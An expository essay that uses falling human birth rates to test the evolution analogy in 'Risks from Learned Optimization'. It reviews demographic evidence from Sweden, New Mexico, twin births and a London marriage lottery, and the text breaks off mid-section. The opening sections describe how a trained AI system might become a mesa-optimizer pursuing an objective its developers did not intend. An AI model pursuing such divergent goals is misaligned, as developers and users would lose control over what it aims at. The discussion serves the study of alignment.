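# Contraception, falling birth rates and human divergence from genetic fitness

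## The claim, and how birth rates can test it

Birth rates have fallen in almost every country over the past two centuries. Around 1800 a woman could expect to bear five or six children. The world average is now a little over two, and in most countries people have far fewer children than they could raise. Demographers and economists have debated the causes for decades. More recently, the decline has interested researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but long after humans became intelligent, they largely gave up big families. Perhaps machine training can likewise produce an intelligent system that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

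*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea with some precision. It uses "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The training procedure for a neural network is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the network's weights. The trained network may be one too, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"). Its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, which need not be the objective the trainers wrote down. For example, a program that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red may have learned to go for doors or to go for red things, and nothing in the training mazes distinguishes the two. If the doors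 were blue and the maze contained other red objects, a program that had learned to go for red things would go to those objects instead of the door.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from outside computing. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics tuned by past selection, without pursuing goals. People also form goals and search among ways of reaching them, which lets them do things with no precedent in their ancestry, such as building computers. Hardly anyone aims to make their own gene variants more common in the population. People can therefore achieve their goals while doing very poorly on genetic fitness, and Hubinger and colleagues call a decision not to have children a "possible example".

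In a footnote, they doubt that the comparison would live up to intense scrutiny and offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An analogy only has to help someone picture the idea, but an existence proof needs a real case in which search inside an organism's head led it away from what selection favoured. Low birth rates are the obvious candidate.

By their own definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so outward behaviour does not settle the question. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in without trying to. A birth rate is outward behaviour. It can fall because couples plan small families, because a new product satisfies an old appetite without producing children, or because rents rise and people marry at thirty. The national total may look much the same in each case. To learn anything about planning, we need cases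 where one cause changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

### Fitness, drives and plans

An individual's fitness is its genetic contribution to later generations. Inclusive fitness also counts its effects on the reproduction of relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Babies who die young add almost nothing to either, so counting births isn't enough to measure fitness. Divergence from fitness is the gap between the number of descendants people leave and the number they could leave in the same conditions. It takes several generations of records to establish whether today's small families create this gap.

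The biological maximum cannot be the benchmark either, because pre-industrial societies stayed far below it. Lee's *The Demographic Transition* (2003) puts the maximum for a whole population at around 15 to 17 births per woman. In the few pre-industrial populations with usable records, the demographer Ansley Coale found between about 4 births per woman (Denmark in the 1780s) and 6 (India in the 1900s). Coale's *The Demographic Transition* (1984) argued that a society with ten or more births per woman would in the long run have had a life expectancy under 15, and would have lost out to neighbours with fewer births and fewer deaths. That argument is about competition between societies, and selection on individuals could still have favoured larger families within each society.

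Natural selection could lead people to reproduce without giving them the aim of leaving descendants. It could do so through evolved drives, which are motives such as the desire for sex, for status or to care for infants that spread because they tended to raise fitness in past conditions. *Fertility Trends and Implications* (Kohler, 2010) recounts that Thomas Malthus, writing in 1798, believed a "passion between the sexes" kept people from limiting their families by choice. As long as sex reliably led to babies, the desire for sex led people to reproduce whether or not they aimed to. Once people can have sex without having babies, the same desire at the same strength yields fewer births.

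Deliberate birth control is any act that aims to avoid a birth, and it does not require a plan for how many children to have. An unmarried couple in the 1890s who used withdrawal because a baby that year would ruin them were practising it, even if they had no opinion about how many children they eventually wanted. There is some evidence that such couples existed. In western Europe, births outside marriage fell in the late nineteenth century along with births within it. Coale doubted that the wish to avoid an illegitimate birth was new, so he took the parallel decline as a sign that skill in preventing births was spreading.

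Explicit planning requires a person to form an aim about the number or timing of children, compare ways to reach it, and act on the comparison. *The Historical Fertility Transition* (Guinnane, 2010) describes a couple who want a specific number of children. They can have them without limiting births and then stop, or they can lower the chance of a birth from the start of the marriage and space the children out. If their method is unreliable and they dislike risk, spacing is the better choice. A couple who reason this way are searching over plans in exactly the sense that Hubinger and colleagues mean. The unmarried couple are a less clear case, because they are looking only about nine months ahead.

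### Fewer deaths, then fewer births

Demographers call the change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Usually deaths fall first, the population swells, and births follow some decades later. Sweden, which has the oldest national system of birth and death records, is a textbook case. Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, gives the figures: of every 1,000 Swedish babies, 270 died before their first birthday in 1800, 107 in 1900 and 3 in 2000, while births per woman began their lasting fall only around 1880. (In France births fell first.)

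Some of the fall in birth rates involves no divergence from fitness, because parents who lose fewer children need fewer births to raise the same number. In the studies that Vogl reviews, falling child mortality reduced the number of children women bore but not the number who survived, so the drop in surviving children needs another explanation.

The standard measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at a given year's rate for each age. Lee puts the world rate at 6.0 in 1800, 5.2 in 1900, 5.0 in 1950 and 2.7 in 2000, but warns that the 1800 figure is a best guess rather than data. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the world rate at 2.25. The rate has fallen further in some countries. Among white Americans it fell from 7.04 in 1800 to 3.56 in 1900, by the estimates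 Guinnane cites, and in South Korea it is now around 0.8.

The rate measures births in a single year, so it dips when many women put off having children, even if each eventually has as many as she otherwise would have. But postponement does not explain the whole fall. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) looked at the number of children women had over their whole lives and found that where this number had fallen low, it had not climbed back.

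Whether a population replaces itself depends on two more quantities. In an approximation that Vogl gives, the long-run growth rate *r* of a population without migration is

*r* ≈ [ln(*g*) + ln(*s*) + ln(TFR)] / *T*

where *g* is the share of births that are girls, *s* the chance that a girl survives to the average age of motherhood, TFR the total fertility rate and *T* the length of a generation. Growth is zero when TFR equals 1/(*g* × *s*). With girls at about 49 per cent of births and survival at 97 or 98 per cent, that comes to 2.1, the familiar replacement level. Where more girls die young it is higher. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it nearer 2.20 for the world, and conclude that humanity has probably slipped below it as of 2026. That is some two decades ahead of the UN's central projection, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall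 below the replacement rate for the first time*.

Some birth rates have fallen too quickly for genetic change to explain the decline. According to Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*, Iran went from more than six children per woman to fewer than three in 10 years, a change that took the United Kingdom 95 years. Genes can't change much in 10 years, so the Iranians who had fewer children had the same evolved drives as their parents.

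### Coale's conditions

Coale led a Princeton study of how births fell across some 700 European provinces, and it turned up no level of literacy, industry or child survival at which decline reliably began. In 1973 he proposed that three conditions must hold before fertility within marriage falls by much:

1. Births are open to conscious choice (he wrote of a "calculus of conscious choice").
2. Fewer births are advantageous to the couple.
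3. Effective methods of avoiding births are available.

Social demographers generally think all three matter. According to Vogl, economists have typically assumed that people were always able to choose and usually had some method available, so they attribute falling birth rates almost entirely to the advantage of a smaller family.

The disagreement matters for the evolution example. If the economists are right, couples in 1800 planned their six children as deliberately as their descendants planned two. In that case, the aim stayed the same and the surroundings changed, as they do for the program in the maze when the doors turn blue. If conscious choice had to arise before birth rates could fall, then custom and appetite determined family size for most of history, and planning later replaced them.

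Parish registers suggest that most couples in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe did not stop having children at a chosen number. Women bore their last child at about 40 on average, as they do today in populations that use no contraception. Couples who stop at a chosen number finish earlier. Demographers call the older pattern natural fertility, meaning that couples do not change their behaviour according to parity, the number of children the woman has already borne.

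But age at last birth tests only for stopping. Guinnane complains that historical demographers have tended to accept only stopping as evidence of fertility control, although several studies have found plenty of spacing early in the transition. The idea of limiting births was also known. Kohler quotes Plato on measures to check propagation, and the Old Testament mentions withdrawal. The registers are consistent with a fair amount of looser planning.

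### Three questions for any decline

Coale's conditions concern when births can fall. For any particular fall, three questions get at how it came about:

1. How much of it passed through deliberate birth control?
2. How much depended on new contraceptive technology?
3. How much came from changed wants and costs among people already able to plan?

The answers overlap, so their percentages will not sum to 100. A couple who take the pill because they can afford school fees for only two children may count under every answer.

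Any cause that changes birth rates must act through the proximate determinants, the factors that directly affect births. Deliberate birth control acts through only some of these, and others include marriage and breastfeeding. Guinnane notes that England and Ireland had about the same number of births per thousand people in 1900, but Ireland's births came from relatively few couples, who had very large families. Among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, women nursed each child for more than three years, which delays the return of ovulation, and had little more than four children each. They wanted more, and by Coale's account called God cruel for not sending them. A fall in births caused by changes in marriage or breastfeeding would be poor evidence of family planning. Age patterns help to distinguish such a fall from one caused by deliberate birth control. In Sweden between 1900 and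 1950, birth rates fell by more than 77 per cent at every age in the forties, while teenagers had more births than before, which is roughly what one would expect if couples were stopping once they had enough children.

If people had always wanted sex without so many babies, and rubber or the pill finally let them have it, then birth rates would have fallen mainly because new technology separated the sex drive from reproduction. The European record fits this account poorly because, as Lee points out, couples there relied on withdrawal. A calculation by Paul David and Warren Sanderson, which Guinnane reports, suggests that this old method could have been enough. A couple who had regular sex and used no contraception would have about nine births in twenty years of marriage. With a method that fails 12.5 per cent of the time, and which they neglect one time in ten, they would have three. The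 calculation leaves out whether people knew of the method and trusted it. According to Coale, some believed that withdrawal caused idiocy, so a housewife could learn otherwise from a neighbour whose husband practised it without harm. As such knowledge spreads, it can reduce births without any new device.

People who could already plan births might have fewer children because children cost more or because they wanted them less. When the international price of butter rose in the nineteenth century, women's wages in Sweden rose too, because women had the advantage in dairy work, and births fell. Vogl cites this finding, by the economist T. Paul Schultz, as evidence that economic conditions mattered. Higher wages meant that mothers gave up more income when they spent time on children, so births could have fallen even if people wanted children as much as before.

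Changes in what people want are harder to observe. Surveys ask women for their desired fertility, the number of children they want. The economist Lant Pritchett showed in 1994 that total fertility is low in countries where women want few children, and researchers who later followed the same countries over time found a relationship about 90 per cent as strong. The survey answers are a little suspect, since a mother of five may not want to tell an interviewer that she wanted three. John Casterline and Laila El-Zeini avoided this problem by recording what groups of women wanted at one survey and counting the births before the next. Births still tracked wishes closely, though somewhat more were unwanted than the usual questions suggest.

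## Sweden and New Mexico: whether small families lower fitness

A woman who wants two children and has two may also be doing well by the standard of natural selection, because having fewer offspring can lead to more descendants. In *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (2002), Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues point out that birds in variable conditions adjust the number of eggs they lay in ways that tend to maximise how many young survive. A bird that always laid as many eggs as it could might raise fewer young, because there would be too little food for them all.

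Human parents might be doing something similar. Two children who get all of their parents' money and attention could grow up healthier and richer than four who share it, and might then raise larger families themselves. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where "quality" means a child's ability to survive and reproduce. If the trade-off were steep enough, today's small families would leave the most descendants in the long run, and having few children would not be a divergence from fitness.

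For a long time, the argument over whether small families lower fitness was mostly theoretical. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies of whether low fertility could eventually increase fitness did not examine what people did. A proper test requires records that follow the same families for several generations, and few places have them.

### Uppsala, 1915 to 2009

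In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) began with the 14,192 live births at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They traced 98 per cent of the babies through parish archives and excluded 139 who later emigrated permanently, leaving a cohort of 13,672. They used national registers to identify the cohort's descendants up to the end of 2009. By then essentially all of the grandchildren had been born, but great-grandchildren were still being born.

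Goodman and colleagues also knew how many children the cohort's parents had and what the head of the household did for a living, so they could follow the effects of one couple's family size through three generations of descendants. The table compares the descendants of couples who had one or two children with those of couples who had seven or more.

| Generation | Entered university, from 1–2 child families | Entered university, from 7+ child families | Children each, from 1–2 child families | Children each, from 7+ child families |
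|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort born 1915–29 | 14.8% | 4.0% | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Their children | 37.0% | 27.9% | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Their grandchildren (by 2009) | 41.4% | 37.8% | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Small families clearly improved their descendants' social and economic position. The university gap narrowed with each generation but persisted into the third, and it widened when Goodman and colleagues adjusted for the parents' social class, the mother's age and other circumstances of the birth. Cohort members from small families also had better school marks and higher incomes. Class explained far more of the variation in whether cohort members went to university than the number of children their parents had (11.2 per cent against 2.0 per cent). Well-off families benefited most from having few children, possibly because the state paid for everybody's basic schooling, while parents had to divide their own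 money for extras such as private tuition among their children.

Growing up in a small family did not lead to more descendants. Cohort members from small families were somewhat more likely to reach the age of 16 (90.4 per cent, against 87.1 per cent from the largest families), but in the next generation more than 99 per cent survived whatever the size of the original family. People from small families had no more children than people from large ones. They had fewer grandchildren, but about three-quarters of the adjusted difference arose because people descended from large families started having children earlier, and so had more births by 2009.

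Timing is a nuisance for anyone trying to measure fitness, because a count of great-grandchildren on a fixed date rewards families that reproduce early. Goodman and colleagues got round this by estimating the births still to come. For each living descendant they worked out an expected number of future children from Swedish birth and death rates in 2009, given the person's age, sex and existing children. (A childless woman of 39, for instance, had about a 7 per cent chance of a birth in the next year.) They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member and added up the results:

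estimated fitness = Σ (relatedness × expected future births)

Relatedness is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild. A newborn great-grandchild who can expect two children therefore adds an eighth of two, or 0.25.

Estimated fitness rose in an essentially straight line with the number of children, among people from richer and poorer homes alike. It did not flatten even at the largest family sizes, whereas it would have peaked and then fallen if moderate families were best in the long run. The correlation between a cohort member's number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84. Some of that is built into the calculation, since every extra child starts another line of descendants. But these extra lines were not small, as they would have been if growing up with many siblings had led children to have far fewer children of their own.

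Goodman and colleagues measured the original parents' family size from the 1930 census or from hospital records, so some families they classed as small later grew. The findings did not change when they restricted the analysis to people with census data, or to those born by 1920. Family sizes were also not randomly assigned, which is a harder problem. Couples who had many children may have been unusually healthy, or may have had unusually helpful relatives, in ways the registers do not capture. That could hide a disadvantage of large families.

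The calculation also covers only direct descendants, whereas inclusive fitness counts effects on other relatives. To make up for having two fewer children by helping siblings, a person would need to bring about four nieces or nephews who would not otherwise have existed, because a niece or nephew shares half as many of the person's genes as a child does. That seems unlikely when the siblings are having small families too.

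### Albuquerque and earlier populations

Sweden has an unusually strong welfare state, and growing up in a large family might do more harm where parents have to pay for more themselves. Sweden can be compared with New Mexico, where Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and their co-workers collected family histories from some 7,000 men in Albuquerque in the early 1990s. In 1995 they reported that the men most often had two children, but those with more than twelve had the most grandchildren. Children from large families got less education and earned less, as in Uppsala, but did not have fewer children of their own.

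Kaplan's group also found that higher-earning men had no more children than lower-earning men. In pre-industrial societies with usable records, wealthier or more powerful men generally had more children. Better-paid men in Albuquerque could presumably have raised larger families than their neighbours, but spent the money on other things.

Goodman and colleagues describe the Albuquerque sample as opportunistic, and it left out women. Ulrich Mueller found a similar result in 2001 among American military personnel and German physicians, who are also not typical of the general population. But these samples are atypical in different ways, and the results were similar in the Uppsala cohort, which resembles Sweden as a whole in fertility and infant mortality.

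Having fewer children seems to have made more sense in some earlier populations. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. Among landless families, but not landowning ones, each further birth added less to the mother's fitness than the one before. Studies of a few traditional societies, including the Kipsigis of Kenya, who farm and keep cattle, also suggest that people had close to the number of children that maximised fitness, although the evidence is disputed.

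In one respect, the trade-off has become sharper as countries have grown rich. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, argue that children in traditional communities help support themselves and have many relatives to look after them, which eases the competition between siblings. In a modern economy, children do little productive work, relatives live further away, and a good job takes years of expensive education, so siblings compete harder for their parents' money. But losing this competition now rarely stops anyone from surviving or having children.

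### How much better two children would have to do

The Uppsala averages can be used to calculate how large an advantage a couple with two children would need to have as many descendants as a couple with four. Cohort members from families of one or two had 1.65 children each, and those from families of three or four had 1.68. These averages include people who died young, so they allow for differences in survival. In the next generation, the averages were 1.78 and 1.84.

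- **Two-child family:** 2 children, 2 × 1.65 = 3.3 grandchildren, 3.3 × 1.78 = 5.9 great-grandchildren.
- **Four-child family:** 4 children, 4 × 1.68 = 6.7 grandchildren, 6.7 × 1.84 = 12.4 great-grandchildren.

To match the larger family's number of grandchildren, each child of the two-child couple would have needed 3.36 children, about double the number they had. To catch up over two generations instead, the small family's descendants would have needed, in each generation, about 41 per cent more children per person than their counterparts in the larger family, because two increases of that size double the total (√2 × √2 = 2). In the register, they had slightly fewer children per person in both generations.

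University places and higher incomes would have to lead to many extra births to close a gap of that size. Small errors in the Swedish averages do not change the conclusion.

### Three evolutionary explanations

In 1998, the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed the attempts to explain small families. Small families might be adaptive, might result from evolved drives operating in new conditions, or might spread by cultural transmission. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) sorts later hypotheses partly by whether they concern the origin, spread or persistence of low fertility. The explanations can therefore be combined; for example, evolved drives might start a decline that imitation then carries further.

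One hypothesis is that **small families are adaptive** because parents with few children pass on so much wealth and status that they eventually have more descendants than parents with many. It predicts that the number of descendants peaks at a moderate family size, at least after enough generations. The hypothesis doesn't depend on how much parents plan. Birds adjust their broods without planning, and a couple worried about school fees could reach the same result by reasoning.

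The Uppsala data are strong evidence against this account, but four generations of peaceful Swedish history can't rule out every version. James Boone and Karen Kessler argued in 1999 that status might raise fitness in rare disasters, when high-ranking families survive and others die. That is possible, but in the example above the four-child line is 2.1 times as large by the third generation, so the two-child line would have to survive the disaster at more than twice the larger line's rate to match it in size. If the two lines kept choosing two and four children, the ratio between them would double with every further generation.

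One explanation for falling birth rates is that evolved drives are operating in new conditions. In its simplest version, contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having babies. This requires very little planning beyond the decision to avoid a pregnancy, but on its own, it doesn't easily explain the European couples who relied on withdrawal.

Kaplan's version gives more weight to what parents invest in their children. It starts from the fact that people were foragers for nearly all of their evolution, and that a forager's wealth was mostly food. A mother's diet and how long she breastfed affected how soon she could conceive again, so foragers with more food had more children without having to decide to. Foraging also takes years to learn, and children did not produce as much food as they ate until late adolescence or early adulthood. Selection therefore favoured parents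 who taught their children more when the extra teaching helped.

Money largely broke the link between a family's wealth and a mother's fertility, because parents can spend a pay rise on schooling or a bigger house without any effect on ovulation. Where wages depend heavily on education, parents' old sensitivity to the value of learning leads them to spend more on each child and have fewer. Falling child mortality has the same effect, because parents can expect to pay for a full upbringing for almost every child. Evidence that the desire for status drives this spending comes mainly from countries with fierce competition over schooling, such as South Korea.

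If this account is right, descendants should be richer but no more numerous, which is what the Swedish and American studies found. Kaplan and colleagues also expected very low fertility mainly among educated people, who put off having children the longest. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school averaged 2.77 children, and those with graduate degrees averaged 1.43.

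In Kaplan's version, parents weigh how many children to have against what they can give each one. They want their children to do well in life and are not trying to maximise their number of great-grandchildren. Kaplan's version also allows for plans that fail. For example, a couple who want more than one child may wait until both have secure jobs and then be unable to conceive a second.

**Small families spread by cultural transmission.** An idea that leads people to have fewer surviving children can become more common, because people pass ideas to others besides their children, whereas a gene with only that effect would become rarer. A childless schoolteacher, for example, can influence thirty pupils a year. In a mathematical model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), cultural evolution can lower fertility in a way that biological evolution cannot.

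The kin influence hypothesis adds a reason why this should happen as societies modernise. Relatives have a genetic interest in each other's children and are more likely than friends or colleagues to encourage each other to have them. When people move to cities and spend less time with their kin, they get less of this encouragement, and customs that favour large families gradually weaken.

If culture is the main cause, falling birth rates should spread between places in contact, such as those that share a language, even if their economies differ. The spread of small families in France is relevant to that prediction. Couples who copy their neighbours need to plan little themselves. But they may be copying the habit of planning, in which case both imitation and deliberate choice contribute to their small families.

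The Uppsala data are strong evidence against the adaptive account, but they cannot show which of the other two is right. A couple who had a small family because they worried about their children's prospects would have the same entries in the register as a couple who did so because their neighbours did.

### Whether selection now favours larger families

If people with more children leave proportionately more descendants, any inherited inclination to have a large family should be spreading now. Its speed depends on how strongly the inclination is inherited. Animal and plant breeders estimate the change in a trait over one generation with the equation

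*R* = *h*² × *S*

where *R* is the change in the average, *h*² the share of the variation that is due to genes passed on in a simple additive way, and *S* the amount by which parents, counted once for each child they have, differ from the average of their generation. When the trait is family size itself, *S* equals the variance divided by the mean, because a parent of six counts six times and a childless person not at all.

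The Uppsala cohort had a mean of 1.7 children and a standard deviation of roughly 1.4, which makes *S* about 1.2. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the variation were genetic. If nothing else changed, average family size would then rise by about 0.12 children per generation, taking over two centuries to add one child. Steady selection against small families could therefore be hard to notice during a decline in birth rates as fast as Iran's.

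Parents and children in the cohort resembled each other only weakly in family size. People from families of seven or more had the same average number of children as people from families of one or two, and in the next generation the difference was only 0.08 children. Even that difference may reflect upbringing rather than genes, since Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data.

They do report that one of the most consistent findings from other studies is selection for an earlier first birth, in both sexes and in traditional and modern populations. That could favour people who are keen to have children, but it could equally favour people who leave school early or are careless with contraception.

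Wanting children is also different from being physically able to have them. When most couples stop at two, a couple who could have had ten leave no more children than a couple who barely managed two. *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that selection for genes that raise fertility has weakened for this kind of reason, and that assisted conception may help keep genes for poor fertility in the population. So selection for wanting children may be getting stronger while selection for being able to conceive them gets weaker.

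Children can also inherit culture from their parents. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist found that if children tend to take after their parents in family size, for whatever reason, fertility should eventually rise again, because people with large families raise more of the next generation. In their model, fertility stays low only if new ways of life that go with small families keep appearing and children from large families keep adopting them.

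## Before the decline: twins and a London marriage lottery

If couples were already limiting their families before birth rates fell, the arrival of planning cannot explain the fall. In 1966 the Swedish sociologist Gösta Carlsson compared two explanations. Birth control within marriage may have been an innovation that spread as people learned of it, or the decline may have been an adjustment, in which couples who already had some control over births used it more as their circumstances changed. Carlsson favoured adjustment. He thought other researchers had made too much of the delays between one region's decline and the next, which look like the spread of an idea, and he did not assume that couples had started out with no control.

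Birth control was new to some people. Henderson (2026) recounts in *Endogenous fertility in pre-transition England* that the English radical Francis Place, born in 1771, married young and fathered 15 children. Place claimed that birth control had never occurred to him until a colleague brought contraceptive sponges from France in 1818. He then published one of the first English pamphlets in favour of it. His neighbours may have known more than he did, but hardly any of them left an account.

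### Natural fertility, stopping and spacing

The French demographer Louis Henry defined natural fertility as fertility without deliberate birth control. Birth rates varied considerably among the 13 populations he gave as examples. In practice, he looked for signs that couples stopped having children once they had as many as they wanted, and later researchers did the same. *Pathways to Low Fertility*, like Guinnane, objects to treating stopping as the only evidence of birth control, and attributes the practice to old records that could not reveal any other kind of control.

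Two couples might marry at 25, each wanting four children. One couple have them at 26, 28, 30 and 32 and then stop. The other couple leave four years between births and have their last child at 39. Both are planning, but in a parish register the second couple look much like people who did not plan and happened to conceive slowly.

The standard test for stopping, Coale's index *m*, compares each population with the Hutterites, an Anabaptist group who married early and forbade contraception. The index is zero if the birth rate at every age is the same fraction of the Hutterite rate, and it rises if births drop off faster among older wives, as they would if couples were stopping. Most European populations scored close to zero before their birth rates fell. However, Clark, Cummins and Curtis point out in *Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations*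 (2020) that nobody had tested whether the comparison populations were themselves free of birth control. They also cite simulations by the demographer Barbara Okun in which *m* stayed below 0.2 even when 40 per cent of couples were effectively limiting their families.

### Whether people had a number in mind

To stop at four children, a couple must first think of four as a possible aim. In 1992 the demographer Etienne van de Walle argued that many people before the decline did not think of family size as a number. According to N-IUSSP's *cognition driven demographic transition*, demographers usually study people's motives and available methods, and rarely consider this earlier step. People without a number in mind could still decide it was too soon for another baby.

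Some people still give no number when surveys ask how many children they would ideally have. *Unrealized fertility among women in low and middle-income countries* reports non-numeric answers from 29 per cent of women aged 44 to 48 in Chad, 25 per cent in Afghanistan and 19 per cent in Ethiopia, but from fewer than 1 per cent in India, Nepal, South Africa and Angola. Angola still has a high birth rate, so being able to name a number does not lead directly to small families. Most women in Chad did name a number, and their average ideal was 9.1 children.

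A refusal to give a number is also hard to interpret. In *Gender norms and family planning amongst pastoralists in Kenya*, a young nomadic man told interviewers that Allah had already settled the matter, "not us deciding, so ask another question please". He may never have thought about a number or may have considered it improper to name one. A young woman in the same study said that some women used family planning, while for others it was just fate.

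### What couples did after twins

Nobody can ask eighteenth-century couples how many children they wanted, so Clark and colleagues used twin births to test whether couples had a target number. Twins give a couple one more child than they were expecting. Suppose a couple want six children and their third delivery produces twins. They now need one fewer delivery and should still finish with six. A couple with no target would carry on as before and finish with one more child than they would otherwise have had.

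In practice, even couples with a target would have some extra births after twins. Twins died young more often than single children, so some parents would have had to replace them. Other parents would have had twins when they wanted only one more child. Clark and colleagues combine these effects in a formula:

expected extra births = 2 × (1 − *t*/*s*) × (1 − *f*) + *f*

Here *t* is a twin's chance of surviving to 14, *s* is a single child's chance, and *f* is the share of births that are the last a couple plan. For English marriages between 1730 and 1879, *t* was 0.55, *s* was 0.65 and *f* would have been 0.17, which gives 0.43 extra births. If couples had no target, there would be 1 extra birth.

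Clark and colleagues tested this on village records from France, Catholic registers from Québec, genealogies of English families with rare surnames, and the registers of 26 English parishes. They compared mothers of the same age who had already had the same number of births, because twins are more common among older mothers and in later births.

| Population | Extra births expected if every couple had a target | Extra births found | Standard error |
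|---|---|---|---|
| France, before 1789 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Québec, marriages before 1830 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| England, genealogies, marriages before 1880 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| England, parish registers, 1538–1826 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| England, births 1900–49 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

In three of the four early samples, a twin birth raised the number of births by almost exactly one, whether the twins came early or late in the marriage. In Québec, the gap before the next birth hardly changed. By the early twentieth century, when English couples were clearly limiting their families, the increase had fallen well below one.

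The parish registers are the exception, probably because some of the supposed twins were ordinary siblings. English parents sometimes had two children of different ages baptised on the same day. Only 59 per cent of the supposed twins were of the same sex, compared with about 70 per cent expected for real twins. Counting ordinary siblings as twins lowers the estimate.

These averages don't rule out that a minority of couples had a target family size. At 95 per cent confidence, up to about 35 per cent of couples in France and in the English genealogies could have had one, but only about 5 per cent in Québec. Counting children who survived to 14, instead of births, raises the Québec limit to about half.

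Henderson also objects that women who are biologically more likely to have non-identical twins may conceive more easily. Mothers of twins might therefore have had larger families anyway, which could hide an effort to have fewer children. Clark and colleagues checked whether couples who had their second child soon after their first were more likely to have twins, and found no such link.

Rickard, Vullioud and colleagues (2022), in *Mothers with higher twinning propensity had lower fertility in pre-industrial Europe*, explain why researchers had believed that mothers of twins were unusually fertile. A woman who gives birth ten times has ten chances of having twins, so mothers of twins will have more births on average even if they conceive no more easily than anyone else. When Rickard and colleagues analysed 105,833 births one by one, they found that women prone to twins had, if anything, slightly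 fewer births.

But they also found that mothers were less likely to have another birth after twins than after a single child. Courtiol, Vullioud and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to: Maternal capacity, twinning and fertility*, note the same pattern in Estonia and suggest physical harm or family planning as possible reasons. Harm to mothers may explain part of the disagreement with Clark and colleagues, who counted all of a father's children, including those by later wives, in Québec and the English genealogies. In Québec, 1.3 per cent of mothers died after a single birth and 4.0 per cent after twins, and many of the widowers remarried.

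The twin test also can't show whether couples who wanted more children than they managed to have knew how to limit births. A couple who hoped for eight and never got past six had no reason to hold back after twins. The test also can't detect couples who put off a birth after a bad harvest. Clark and colleagues doubt that couples who could limit births would have done so only in hard times, since a house full of children strained a family's budget just as much.

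### Raine's lottery

Henry Raine, a brewer who grew rich supplying sailors in London's docklands, founded a charity school in 1719 and left money for a marriage lottery among its former pupils. Twice a year between 1758 and 1872, up to six women aged 22 or over drew sealed tickets from a tin canister, and losers could enter again. The winner received £100 on her wedding day if she married a suitable member of the Church of England within six months. In the 1780s, girls from the school earned about £3 a year as servants, so the prize was worth more than thirty years' wages.

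The lottery gave randomly chosen women a strong reason to marry early. Women who won their first draw should therefore have been no healthier or keener on children than those who lost. Henderson searched London's marriage and baptism records for women from the roughly 228 draws and traced the families of 103 of them. Winners married earlier, but Henderson does not report by how much.

If couples do nothing to control births, the expected number is simply

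births = years of marriage × births per year

In English parishes of the period, women who married in their late twenties had a birth about every 22.65 months in the first years of marriage. An extra year of marriage should therefore have added about 0.53 births (12/22.65). Among the women in the lottery, marrying a year earlier added an estimated 0.18 births by age 30 (standard error 0.14) and made almost no difference by 35 (−0.02, standard error 0.22). Henderson infers that the women who married earlier left longer gaps between births, which offset the extra time.

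They could have done so without any device. Henderson calculated that a couple who have sex once a week instead of twice can expect to wait 61 per cent longer between births. Some couples used withdrawal, and wives who could not count on their husbands' cooperation avoided sex by staying up late working, sharing a bed with the children or complaining of pains.

With only 103 families, the conclusion depends a good deal on the figure expected without birth control. Both estimates are about two and a half standard errors from 0.53. But 0.53 is probably too high for women followed to the age of 35, because births slowed to about one every 33 months after the first five years of marriage. In one appendix check, Henderson uses 0.40 instead, and both estimates are within two standard errors of that.

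The records are also incomplete. Henderson could not observe childless couples, and filled in a missing birth wherever a family had a gap of more than about seven years. Any baptisms still missing would make couples appear to have had fewer children per year of marriage, which is easy to mistake for birth control. Winners were also easier to trace, because the charity recorded their husbands' names, but the results changed little when Henderson gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to trace. Births were counted at ages 30 and 35, so they do not establish that the women ended up with families of the same size.

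The £100 could also have affected births directly. To deal with this, Henderson compared 44 women who all received the money, some at their first draw and some at their second. In this group, marrying a year later appeared to add 1.48 births by age 35 (standard error 0.78). It is hard to see how a delay could raise births by that much, so much of the estimate is probably noise.

Even if the gaps did lengthen, the couples may not have intended it. Couples who have been married longer may have sex less often for reasons other than avoiding pregnancy. The lottery is good evidence that something besides length of marriage affected births, but weaker evidence that couples deliberately spaced them.

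### The dispute over birth spacing in England

Much more evidence on birth spacing comes from the same 26 parishes that gave the odd result for twins. In *Malthus in the Bedroom*, Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2017) analysed 62,223 births in 15,845 families between 1540 and 1850. They reported that couples waited longer for the next child when wages were low and when they already had more surviving children.

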